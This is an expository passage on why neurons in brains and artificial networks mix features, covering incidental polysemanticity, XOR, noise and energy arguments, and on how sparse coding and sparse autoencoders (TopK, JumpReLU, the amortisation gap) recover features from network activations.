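With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing a winning neuron, and half of these pairs have opposite signs, so we expect about n²/4m mixed neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 mixed neurons in a network of 256 neurons, or 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of sizes followed the formula closely. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

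This result depends heavily on the data. Sharing a neuron does no harm because no input contains both a dog and an aeroplane. If both appeared together, their effects would cancel, and training would favour separating them. Unrelated features may rarely coincide in real data, but the experiment doesn't show how rare this must be. The result also depends on the hidden neurons having no ReLU, since a ReLU would prevent a neuron resting at zero from signalling aeroplanes by going lower.

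Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. This makes the idea relevant to brains, whose neurons are noisy, but the evidence so far comes from small artificial networks.

Noise could also make neurons mix features indirectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, encourages a network to store each feature redundantly. With 100 neurons, each of 60 features could have its own neuron, but storing every feature twice would take 120, so some neurons would have to respond to more than one feature.

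### Combinations that a weighted sum can't compute

Some mixed neurons are useful because of what they compute. Suppose an animal must respond when exactly one of two features is present. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR.

| a | b | ab | Required response | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No weighted sum of a and b can produce the required responses, even with a constant added. For any such sum, the values for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the values for "only a" and "only b". For exclusive-or, the first total must be 0 and the second must be 2. Applying a threshold to the sum doesn't help either, because two values below the threshold can't have the same total as two values above it.

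If a third neuron fires only when both features are present, its activity is ab, and a + b − 2ab gives the right answer every time. A ReLU neuron can compute ab as ReLU(a + b − 1). A linearly mixed neuron, such as 0.7a + 0.3b, doesn't help, because any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b.

Mice have neurons that could do this. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice trained to turn left or right based on a remembered cue and a later one. The rewarded direction was the exclusive-or of the two cues. Neurons across the back of the cortex combined memory and vision nonlinearly, and many of them fired for one type of trial. A fairly small number of cells represented the rewarded direction accurately. Switching off parts of this network impaired the animals' choices, which suggests they need it for the task.

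Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues used their recordings in monkey prefrontal cortex to make a broader argument about dimensionality. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes dimensionality as the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify every pattern of activity. With neurons for a and b alone, the four conditions are the corners of a square. Adding a neuron for ab lifts one corner out of the plane, so the four points become the corners of a three-sided pyramid.

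There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "yes" and "no". A weighted sum of a and b followed by a threshold can produce 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the ab neuron to the sum makes all 16 possible. For three features there are 256 ways, and neurons for the single features allow only 104. If the activity spans as many dimensions as the number of conditions permits, every division is possible. For the 24 conditions in the monkeys' task, that would be 2²⁴ divisions, or nearly 17 million. A later brain area could then learn a new rule just by changing its weights.

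Random connections can provide much of this flexibility. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) give the example of Kenyon cells, which process smells in the fruit fly brain. The connections to these cells are close to random and increase the input's dimensionality roughly tenfold.

### Why more mixing makes generalising harder

When a population of neurons separates every combination of features, a rule learned on some combinations is harder to apply to new ones. Suppose a monkey learns to press a button for faces but not houses, while always being told to remember the picture. If one neuron responds to faces whatever the instruction, the rule can still work when the monkey is told to ignore the picture. If one neuron responds to "face to remember" and another to "face to ignore", training changes only the first neuron's weight, and the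 monkey must learn the rule again for the second.

Omri Barak and colleagues showed in 2013 that the sparseness of mixed neurons controls this trade-off. Neurons with a high threshold fire for few combinations, which makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Lowering the threshold makes them fire for more combinations, so similar inputs activate overlapping groups of neurons and a learned response carries over more easily. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* applies this reasoning to the fruit fly. If each smell activated only one Kenyon cell, the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells could represent at most 2,000 smells, and the fly would miss a smell whenever that cell failed to fire. It would also fail to treat slightly different versions of a smell as the same.

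Linearly mixed neurons add no dimensions, so they don't help with exclusive-or, but they might be useful for generalising. If a neuron's response to a gaze direction is the same in every social situation, a readout trained in one situation can work in another. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* describes a search for such neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala.

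The amount of mixing may depend on an animal's training. Whittington and colleagues suggest that an animal trained for a long time on a few trial types might treat each type as a separate category, while an animal that must handle new combinations might do better with separate neurons for each feature. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* draws a similar contrast between two models of neural responses in monkeys performing a task with colour, shape and the exclusive-or of the two. Random mixing makes combinations easy to distinguish but generalises poorly, while a smaller set of task-related responses generalises well but makes combinations harder to distinguish. The models predict different distributions of cells when each cell is plotted by the effects of colour, shape and their interaction on its response.

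### Combinations are easier to tell apart in noise

Nonlinear mixing could be useful even if an animal never needs to compute exclusive-or. Johnston and colleagues compared how reliably a noisy population of neurons can transmit information using different codes with the same energy, measured as the sum of squared firing rates.

A pure code for squares and triangles that can be red or blue has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour. A red square activates two of the four neurons at strength 1, so its energy is 2. Changing the shape switches one neuron off and another on, which moves the activity by a squared distance of 2. A fully mixed code also has four neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour. Changing the shape moves its activity by the same distance, but its energy is only 1. If both codes use the same energy, the mixed code's responses to a red square and a red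 triangle are about 41 per cent further apart (a factor of √2), so it takes more noise to make a reader confuse them.

For K features with n possible values each, a code in which every neuron responds to a combination of O values has

squared distance ÷ energy = 2O/K

where the distance is between the two closest responses. The drawback is the number of neurons, which is nᴼ multiplied by the number of ways to choose O features from K. For six features with ten values each:

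| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons | Squared distance ÷ energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Full mixing can also make errors more serious. In the shapes and colours example, a red square is as far from a blue triangle as from a red triangle, so noise can change both features as easily as one. In the pure code, a mistake about one feature is more likely than a mistake about both. The full benefit of mixing also requires far more neurons than pure coding does, so it is not a way to cope with a shortage of neurons.

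This argument concerns the population and doesn't determine how single neurons respond. Rotating the activity preserves all the distances, so a code in which nearly every neuron responds to every input can be just as reliable, although Johnston and colleagues note that it may need more complicated wiring. They also report mixed selectivity in the brain in cases where it doesn't enable a useful linear readout. This fits the reliability argument better than the exclusive-or argument.

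Computation and reliability can both be reasons for mixing in artificial networks as well as brains. In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, networks that had to learn nonlinear mappings contained mixed neurons, but the mixing decreased towards the output. Mixed neurons don't have to be polysemantic, though. A neuron that fires only for red squares can be monosemantic, like the cell for a face to remember. A neuron that fires for many unrelated combinations, as a randomly connected one may, is more like the cat-and-car neuron.

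### Energy can favour pure neurons

If a feature can lower a neuron's activity, the neuron needs a resting rate high enough to stay above zero. A neuron that several features can lower may need a higher resting rate than a pure one, which uses more energy.

Suppose two features vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows one of them needs a resting rate of 1 to keep its firing rate from falling below zero. Its average squared rate is the variance of the feature plus the square of the resting rate, or 1/3 + 1, which comes to about 2.67 for two pure neurons. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both can lower the same neuron's rate at once, by up to 1.41 in total, so each neuron needs a resting rate of 1.41. Its average squared rate is then 1/3 + 2, or about 4.67 for the pair.

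Whittington and colleagues proved a general result for independent features with variance σ² that range from −a to a. If the neurons respond linearly and their total variance is fixed at C, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of feature k on neuron j, and the sum covers every neuron and every ordered pair of different features. The first term is the same however the features are arranged. The second is zero only if each neuron has at most one feature.

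They used this idea to explain two types of cell in the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. Grid cells fire at places that form a regular hexagonal pattern, while object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. A simulated network trained to predict places, objects and actions developed both types when it had a ReLU and a penalty on activity and weights. Without the ReLU, it developed a single group of cells with irregular responses.

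In October 2026, Whittington and colleagues corrected one of their theorems, which holds only if the neurons respond linearly. Their counterexample rotates two features and then represents each of the two resulting values with a pair of neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Every neuron mixes the two features, but because the neurons don't need a resting rate, their energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same total readout strength.

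Splitting the original, unrotated features in the same way also gives an energy of 2/3, so energy measured by squared firing rates again doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If energy were measured by the sum of firing rates instead, pure neurons would still use less when features are sparse. A lone feature of strength 1 would use 1 unit of energy on its own neuron but 1.41 when shared equally between two.

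### Energy can also favour mixing

Even with linear neurons, the advantage of pure neurons depends on which combinations of features occur. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that energy can favour mixing if the features never reach certain extremes together. Suppose the two features in the example still range from −1 to 1, but their absolute values never add up to more than 1. Pure neurons still need a resting rate of 1, while the rotated neurons now need only 0.71. If all the allowed combinations are equally likely, the energies change as follows:

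| | Pure neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination occurs | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| The extremes never coincide | 2.33 | 1.33 |

Correlation alone doesn't make neurons mix features. If all the extreme combinations sometimes occur, the best linear code is pure even when some are much more common than others. Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition for purity, and showed in one data set that removing a single critical point changed the best code from pure to mixed. Their theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so even very rare combinations matter. When they let the network give up some accuracy to use less energy, it ignored the rarest ones.

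Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers made the neurons much more mixed than keeping those combinations and making the answers depend on each other to a similar degree.

This could explain why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. When Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward positions fixed for a day, grid patterns shifted towards the rewards, so the cells responded to both place and reward. When Butler and colleagues alternated fixed rewards with randomly placed ones, the patterns rotated but the cells still responded only to place. Reward and place were correlated both times, but only Butler and colleagues allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks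 on a similar task and found that the neurons stayed pure until rewards were fixed in every room. The theory came after the recordings, so an experiment that changed only which combinations were missing would be a stronger test.

Simulations by Dorrell and colleagues also show how pure neurons can look mixed in an experiment. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third responded to both of the others. Pospelov and colleagues' correction can't remove this error, because the experimenter hasn't measured the third object's position.

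### A theorem about one feature per neuron

Zhou and Klindt proved that, under certain conditions, the best network must give each feature its own neuron. This is separate from their theorem about recovering sparse features from mixed neurons. Their assumptions are strong:

- The input contains full information about the features. It belongs to one of several equally common classes, and the class sets the average strength of each feature.
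- Within a class, the features are independent and never negative. Each follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.
- The features are equally unpredictable in every class, which means that multiplying their average strengths gives the same result for each class.
- There are exactly as many neurons as features, and the differences between classes depend on all the features.
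- Activations are never negative, and their total variance within classes is fixed.
- Among the networks that classify as well as possible, training finds one with the lowest average squared activation.

The proof starts from the result that such a network represents the features linearly. Each neuron is therefore a weighted sum of features. No weight can be negative, because a large amount of that feature on its own would push the neuron below zero. For an exponential distribution, the variance equals the square of the average, which leads to

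energy = 2C + 2 Σ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ]

Here C is the fixed variance, Aⱼᵢ is the weight of feature i on neuron j, and rᵢ is the average strength of feature i in a class. E averages over the classes, and the sum covers every neuron and every pair of different features. Since no term in the sum can be negative, the energy is lowest when each neuron has only one feature.

For example, suppose two features both have an average strength of 1 in every class. Two pure neurons have a total variance of 2 and an energy of 4. If the neurons instead mix the features, one with weights 0.8 and 0.6 and the other with 0.6 and 0.8, the total variance is still 2 and no information is lost, but the energy rises to 5.92.

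Under the formula, this pressure should also be weak when two features are rarely strong in the same class, because E[rᵢrₖ] is then small and putting both on one neuron requires little extra energy. Cats and cars might be such a pair. Features that seldom occur together are also the easiest to place in superposition.

Zhou and Klindt simulated 10,000 inputs from five features and 100 classes. A fixed network scrambled the features, and a second network learned to classify the result through five ReLU neurons. They scored each trained network by matching each neuron to a feature and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. Without weight decay, a common method that keeps shrinking the weights during training, only three of ten networks reached 0.90 within a million training steps. With it, all ten did, and their median score was 0.987.

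They then broke the assumptions one at a time, with weight decay in place. The most damaging change was to let features be negative:

| Change | Average match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Features moderately correlated within a class | 0.968 |
| Linear neurons instead of ReLUs | 0.968 |
| Very different unpredictability between classes | 0.662 |
| One in ten feature values made negative | 0.770 |
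| Half of all feature values made negative | 0.049 |

If a feature can take arbitrarily large negative values, no finite resting rate lets a non-negative neuron follow it linearly. The problem with unequal classes was easier to solve, because letting the readout add a constant for each class restored the match to 0.962. Linear neurons did surprisingly well, given that they had stayed mixed in the experiment without weight decay. So non-negative activations are part of the proof but weren't essential in this simulation. Zhou and Klindt point out that the assumptions are sufficient together, but that these tests don't show whether each one is necessary.

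They also looked for signs of such alignment in real systems. If neurons tend to settle on the same underlying features, a neuron that is easy to interpret should have a close counterpart in another network. This held in all twelve comparisons between four image models, and more weakly in language models. In two macaques the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant.

### Telling the causes apart

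Researchers can't tell from mixed responses alone what caused them. In artificial networks, they can look for the cause by retraining from different random weights or changing which features occur together. They can't retrain an adult brain from scratch, but they can change an animal's task and measure more variables.

Rotation and accidental mixing should leave different patterns. Rotation spreads each feature over several neurons, while in the toy model of incidental polysemanticity each feature ends up on one neuron, which it may share with other features. Deliberate combinations should appear as interactions between variables, although random nonlinear mixing can also produce such interactions.

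| Cause | Trace to look for | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | More recoverable features than neurons, with overlapping directions | Toy networks; indirect evidence in large networks |
| Indifference to the axes | Features spread over several neurons, often at right angles, with different mixtures after retraining | Small networks with linear neurons; BERT's output vector is consistent with it |
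| Accident in training | Whole features sharing a neuron despite spare neurons, with different pairs after retraining | Toy networks |
| Redundancy caused by dropout | Copies of each feature on several neurons, and less mixing without dropout | A hypothesis for artificial networks |
| Computing with combinations | Interactions between variables, more dimensions and a linear readout of exclusive-or | Monkey prefrontal cortex, mouse cortex and the hidden layers of trained networks |
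| Protection against noise | Responses further apart for the same energy, even when the task needs no combinations | Mathematical models; mixed cells in several brain areas are consistent with it |
| Missing combinations of features | Less mixing once the missing extremes occur | Small trained networks; two grid-cell experiments fit the pattern |
| An unmeasured variable, which only makes neurons look mixed | Apparent mixing disappears once researchers account for that variable | Simulated recordings from a trained network |

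## How does a dictionary larger than the number of neurons separate the features?

If a network holds more features than it has neurons, no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis. But we can still describe the network's activity with more directions than there are neurons, as long as each pattern of activity uses only a few of them. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary, and the strengths of those directions in one pattern its code. A program has to learn both the dictionary and the codes from many recorded patterns.

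### From photographs to activations

The method began as a theory of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why many cells in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation, size and position. They conjectured that natural images are sparse, meaning that a few elements from a large set can describe any one image. Their program described patches of photographs as weighted sums of small pictures, called basis functions. It learned the basis functions by adjusting them to reproduce the patches accurately with as few large weights as possible.

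Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten nature photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the functions looked like short edges or stripes, much like the preferred stimuli of V1 cells. The functions were less elongated, though, at about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for the cells. Olshausen and Field also tested the program on artificial images built from known elements, and it found those elements even when they overlapped.

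This dictionary had 192 functions for patches of 256 pixels, but the method also allows more functions than pixels. Olshausen and Field examined that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Several overlapping functions can then describe the same part of an image, and the preference for sparse codes determines which ones are used.

A patch of 256 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, so the same procedure works on a list of activations. In the theory of vision, the pixels were the input and the elements of the code stood for neurons. But when researchers apply the method to a network, the neurons' activations are the input and the elements of the code stand for features that nobody has observed directly.

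Researchers first made this transfer with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they appear in. Klindt and colleagues describe several tests in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group, such as "elephant" among numbers. Murphy and colleagues (2012) formed the groups from the elements of a code. People's precision was 46 per cent with a conventional method related to principal component analysis and 92 per cent with a sparse, non-negative code. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found a smaller improvement, from 57 to 71 per cent. Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT in 2021, and researchers later applied it to larger language models.

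### Why PCA and ordinary ICA are not enough

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Its directions are all perpendicular, so it can't return more of them than there are neurons. It returns only two directions for the three features cat, car and dog, which share two neurons at angles of 120 degrees.

Those two directions may not match any of the features either. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, the activity varies equally in every direction of the plane, so PCA can't distinguish one perpendicular pair of directions from another. Olshausen and Field raised a similar objection to using PCA on images. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which can't capture lines and edges, and most of its components spread over the whole image patch.

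Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It can undo the 45-degree rotation of cats and cars unless the strengths follow a bell curve, because the rotated data then look the same as the originals. But ordinary ICA assumes there are as many features as neurons, so it can't find three features on two neurons.

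Extensions of ICA do allow more directions than neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites Liu and Han (2026), who found that ICA performed about as well as sparse autoencoders on language models. That result suggests that earlier versions of ICA were poorly suited to networks, but it doesn't change the limit on how many directions standard ICA can find.

### Many codes for one pattern of activity

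When the dictionary has more directions than there are neurons, many codes produce the same activity. A picture of a cat and a car gives the sum of their directions, (1/2, √3/2). This is exactly opposite to the dog direction, so a dog with strength −1 would produce it too. In fact, the three directions add up to zero, so we can add any number to all three strengths without changing the activity:

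| Cat | Car | Dog | Active features | Sum of absolute strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

All four codes reproduce the activity perfectly, but only the first is correct. The sparsest code, "minus one dog", is wrong. Requiring every strength to be zero or more excludes it and every other code that gives the dog a negative strength. Of the remaining codes, the correct one has both the fewest active features and the smallest sum of strengths.

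This requirement assumes that a feature can be absent or present, but not negative, like a dog in a photograph. A property that can fall on either side of an average, such as brightness, needs two directions in a non-negative dictionary, one for lighter and one for darker.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes the general problem of solving a system with more unknowns than equations. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, so we need to know when the sparsest one is unique and whether a practical method can find it. Trying every combination is impractical because there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 active features from 10,000.

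Sparse coding therefore replaces the number of active features with a quantity that is easier to minimise. For a pattern h, a dictionary of directions d and a code z, it minimises

|h − Σ zᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the sum that the code describes. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Each direction must have length 1. Otherwise, a program could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

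Penalizing the absolute value helps the program reduce a strength gradually towards zero, because each small reduction lowers the penalty. A penalty on the number of active features would stay the same if a strength fell from 0.3 to 0.2, since either value counts as one active feature. Other penalties also work. Olshausen and Field used log(1 + x²) for their main results and got similar results with |x|.

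### When the sparse code is unique

A dictionary's spark determines when two different sparse codes can produce the same activity. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If every pattern has at most K active features and the spark is greater than 2K, each pattern has only one code with at most K active features.

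Suppose two different codes, each with at most K active features, gave the same activity. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2K directions with non-zero strengths, and those directions, weighted by their strengths, would sum to zero. They would then be linearly dependent, but the spark rules this out for 2K directions or fewer.

The triangle has a spark of 3, because no two of its directions lie along the same line but all three add to zero. This guarantees a unique code only if one feature is active at a time. The same guarantee for two active features would require a spark of at least 5, but a plane allows at most 3 because any three directions in it are linearly dependent. The code for a cat and a car is unique only because we also required non-negative strengths. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and any pattern within a sector is a non-negative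 sum of only the two directions at its edges.

With M neurons, the spark is at most M + 1, and randomly chosen directions almost always reach that value. By this criterion, 200 neurons would be enough for 100 active features, however many features exist in total. The compressed sensing estimate for 100 active features out of a million was much higher, about 921 neurons before multiplying by the constant. The spark only ensures that two codes never produce exactly the same activity. They could still produce activity so similar that a little noise would make one look like the other.

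### Learning the dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. To learn it, sparse coding alternates between two steps. It first keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each pattern, then keeps the codes fixed and changes the dictionary's directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

Suppose the dictionary's direction for cats is 10 degrees off, at (0.98, 0.17) instead of (1, 0). For a picture of a cat, the best strength (ignoring the penalty) is 0.98, which leaves an error of (0.03, −0.17). Olshausen and Field's method moves each direction by a fraction of this error multiplied by the feature's strength. If the fraction is one half, the first correction reduces the angle to about 5 degrees.

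Reducing the error isn't enough to find the right features, because a wrong dictionary can also reproduce the activity perfectly. If we reverse all three directions of the triangle, a cat alone is represented as the sum of "reversed car" and "reversed dog", which increases the penalty from λ to 2λ. But a cat and a car together are represented as a single "reversed dog", which reduces the penalty from 2λ to λ.

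Which dictionary has the lower penalty therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently of the others, always with strength 1. If each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the sum of strengths averages 0.15 with the correct dictionary and 0.28 with the reversed one. The averages are equal when each feature is active on half of the inputs. Above that, the reversed dictionary has the lower penalty, so even a program that minimised the objective perfectly would return the wrong features.

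### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Zhou and Klindt proved that, under certain assumptions, training produces activity from which sparse coding can recover the features. Their Theorem 4.4 concerns networks that learn to label inputs. The labels may depend on many features, but only through R weighted sums of them, where R can be smaller than the number of features. Suppose that:

- the network has at least R neurons,
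- no input has more than K active features,
- the directions that the R sums assign to the features have a spark above 2K, and
- training finds the lowest possible classification loss.

The part of the activity that the readout uses is then a weighted sum of the features, and it has the same spark as the original sums. Each pattern therefore has only one code with at most K active features, even if every neuron is polysemantic.

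The theorem shows that the activity determines the features if the directions are known. It doesn't show that a program can learn those directions from the activity alone. Zhou and Klindt tested both in a simulation, with ten training runs at each of three levels of sparsity. A supervised version of sparse coding recovered the features almost perfectly at all three levels. The best weighted sums explained only a fraction of the variation, equal to R divided by the number of features, which would be two thirds for three features on two neurons.

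Unsupervised dictionary learning was less successful. When only one feature was active at a time, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones, and the correlation fell considerably as more features became active. The supervised method worked in the same networks, so the activity still contained the information and the difficulty was in learning the dictionary.

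Their Theorem 4.2 shows that a network with fewer than R neurons can't pass on all the information that the labels depend on, and that the best it can do is generally a nonlinear function of the features. In simulations with R = 8, nonlinear networks with two, four or six neurons performed better than linear ones, while both were nearly perfect with eight or more. A dictionary describes activity as a sum of fixed directions, so it can't fully describe a network with fewer than R neurons.

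This doesn't rule out superposition, because the theorem compares the number of neurons with R rather than with the number of features. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent 10,000 features linearly if its task depended on only 1,000 weighted sums of them. The proof also assumes that the features can vary freely in every combination, so it doesn't cover strictly sparse features, where at most a few are active at once. Nobody knows R for a large language model, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies to one.

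### Sparse autoencoders

Finding the best code for each pattern separately takes many steps of calculation, and a large dictionary needs hundreds of millions of patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with a formula that gives the code in one step:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

This part of the SAE is the encoder. Each latent, or element of z, has its own weights (a row of Wₑ) and its own bias (an entry of bₑ). The ReLU ensures that no strength is negative. The decoder then reconstructs the activity:

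ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, again with length 1, and b_d is a constant pattern that the decoder adds every time. Training changes the encoder and decoder together to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

on average over the recorded patterns. Apart from b_d, this is the objective of sparse coding with non-negative strengths. The only difference is that the encoder has to use the same weights for every pattern.

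In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained an SAE on the residual stream of the language model GPT-2 Small. The stream has 768 entries for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the SAE described them with 16,896 latents, of which about 36 were active at a time. They trained it on 406 million tokens.

### Shrinkage, and how TopK and JumpReLU avoid it

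The sparsity penalty also reduces the strengths of features that are clearly present. Suppose a single feature has strength f and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. The loss for an estimated strength z is (f − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = f − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is estimated at 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 is estimated at 0.

Overlapping directions can make the problem worse. For the cat and car in the triangle, the best strengths under the penalty are each 1 − λ, or 0.8. The two directions partly cancel, so reducing both strengths together adds less to the reconstruction error than it would if the directions were perpendicular.

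Statisticians have known about this effect, called shrinkage, since Robert Tibshirani described it in 1996. Wright and Sharkey identified it in SAEs in 2024. Several newer types of SAE select the active latents and calculate their strengths separately.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values that the encoder computes and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the values it keeps. Researchers commonly set k between 32 and 150. But every input gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a single comma or a complicated sentence. Batch TopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs together, so some can use more latents than others.

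A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, it doesn't shrink those strengths. Because a count has no useful slope, training has to use an approximate one, called a straight-through estimator.

Suppose three latents have values of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 before the nonlinear function:

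| Value | ReLU after a bias of −0.3 | JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the toy models, a negative bias removes false signals but also weakens the true ones. JumpReLU removes small values without lowering the larger ones. A gated SAE has a similar effect because it uses one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to calculate its strength.

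*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that JumpReLU SAEs have given the most accurate reconstructions for a given level of sparsity but need a lot of tuning, while TopK SAEs are easier to train. It also warns that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

### What a one-step encoder cannot recover

Even after shrinkage is fixed, the one-step encoder is not as good as a full search. In the triangle, the latent for "cat" should return 1 for a cat alone, for a cat with a car and for a cat with a dog. When a latent is active, its value is a weighted sum of the two neurons plus a bias. For this sum to stay the same when a car or a dog appears, the latent's weights must be perpendicular to both the car and dog directions. But these directions point along different lines in a plane, so the only weights perpendicular to both are zero. The latent would then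 return 1 even for an empty picture.

A bias doesn't help, because it adds the same amount in all three cases. JumpReLU and TopK don't help either, because an active latent's value is still a weighted sum plus a bias.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that this happens whenever there are more features than neurons and at least two features can be active together. To return the right strength for every combination of features, each latent would have to respond only to its own feature. With N features, this requires N independent weighted sums, but the encoder can form only as many as there are neurons. O'Neill and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every pattern.

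A slightly larger encoder closes the gap in the triangle. If h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the two neurons, the strength of "cat" is exactly

ReLU(h₁ + |h₂|/√3)

as long as no more than two features are active. For a cat and a car, this is ReLU(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, and for a car alone it is ReLU(−1/2 + 1/2) = 0. An encoder needs only one additional layer of ReLUs to calculate the absolute value.

The proof concerns a very strict standard, perfect recovery of every possible code. In the triangle, the ordinary readout gives 0.5 instead of 1 when two features are active, but it always identifies which two they are. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, proved that a layer of ReLUs can identify the active features with high probability in much larger dictionaries. Their proof requires that the directions are nearly perpendicular, the encoder's weights are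 already close to them, few features are active, and no active feature is too weak. The bias is about twice the expected interference, so it removes nearly all the false signals.

They also found that the reconstruction error is almost flat near the true dictionary, and their experiments suggested that it has a local minimum there. Training that started nearby might therefore stay there, but this doesn't show that training from a random start would find the dictionary. Feature activity in their simulations was also extremely sparse, with only about one or two active features out of as many as 4,096.

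To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, eight neurons and three active features at a time. They compared an SAE with an encoder that had a hidden layer, with full sparse coding, and with a hybrid that used the SAE's dictionary but searched for the best code for each pattern. They scored each method by the average correlation between the recovered and true strengths:

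| What the methods had to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| An encoder, from examples of the true codes | The largest encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The codes, with the true dictionary given | The hidden-layer encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and the hybrid scored highest |
| Both the dictionary and the codes | Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the other methods, which were close together |

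When the methods had to learn everything, sparse coding and the hidden-layer encoder also found directions about 10 per cent closer to the true ones than the SAE's. In a larger test of the first kind, with 1,000 features, 200 neurons and 20 active features, the gap was slightly wider. The differences aren't huge, and O'Neill and colleagues tested basic versions of each method, not TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

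Some researchers also prefer simple encoders because a powerful one might extract features that the network itself doesn't use. If only a long search can recover a feature, the network's next layer may not be able to use it. O'Neill and colleagues reply that allowing only simple encoders is too restrictive, since the activity is itself the result of many layers of computation. In GPT-2 Small, their hidden-layer encoder reconstructed the activity more accurately than the SAE did, while using fewer active latents. But accurate reconstruction doesn't show whether the network uses the features.

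### How large should the dictionary be?

Nobody knows how many features a large network has, so researchers have to choose the number of latents. They usually multiply the number of entries in the activity vector by a chosen expansion factor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists factors of 2 to 4 for the early layers of language models, 4 to 8 for middle layers and 8 to 16 for late ones. These factors reflect common practice rather than estimates of how many features exist. O'Neill and colleagues used a factor of 22 for a middle-to-late layer of GPT-2 Small.

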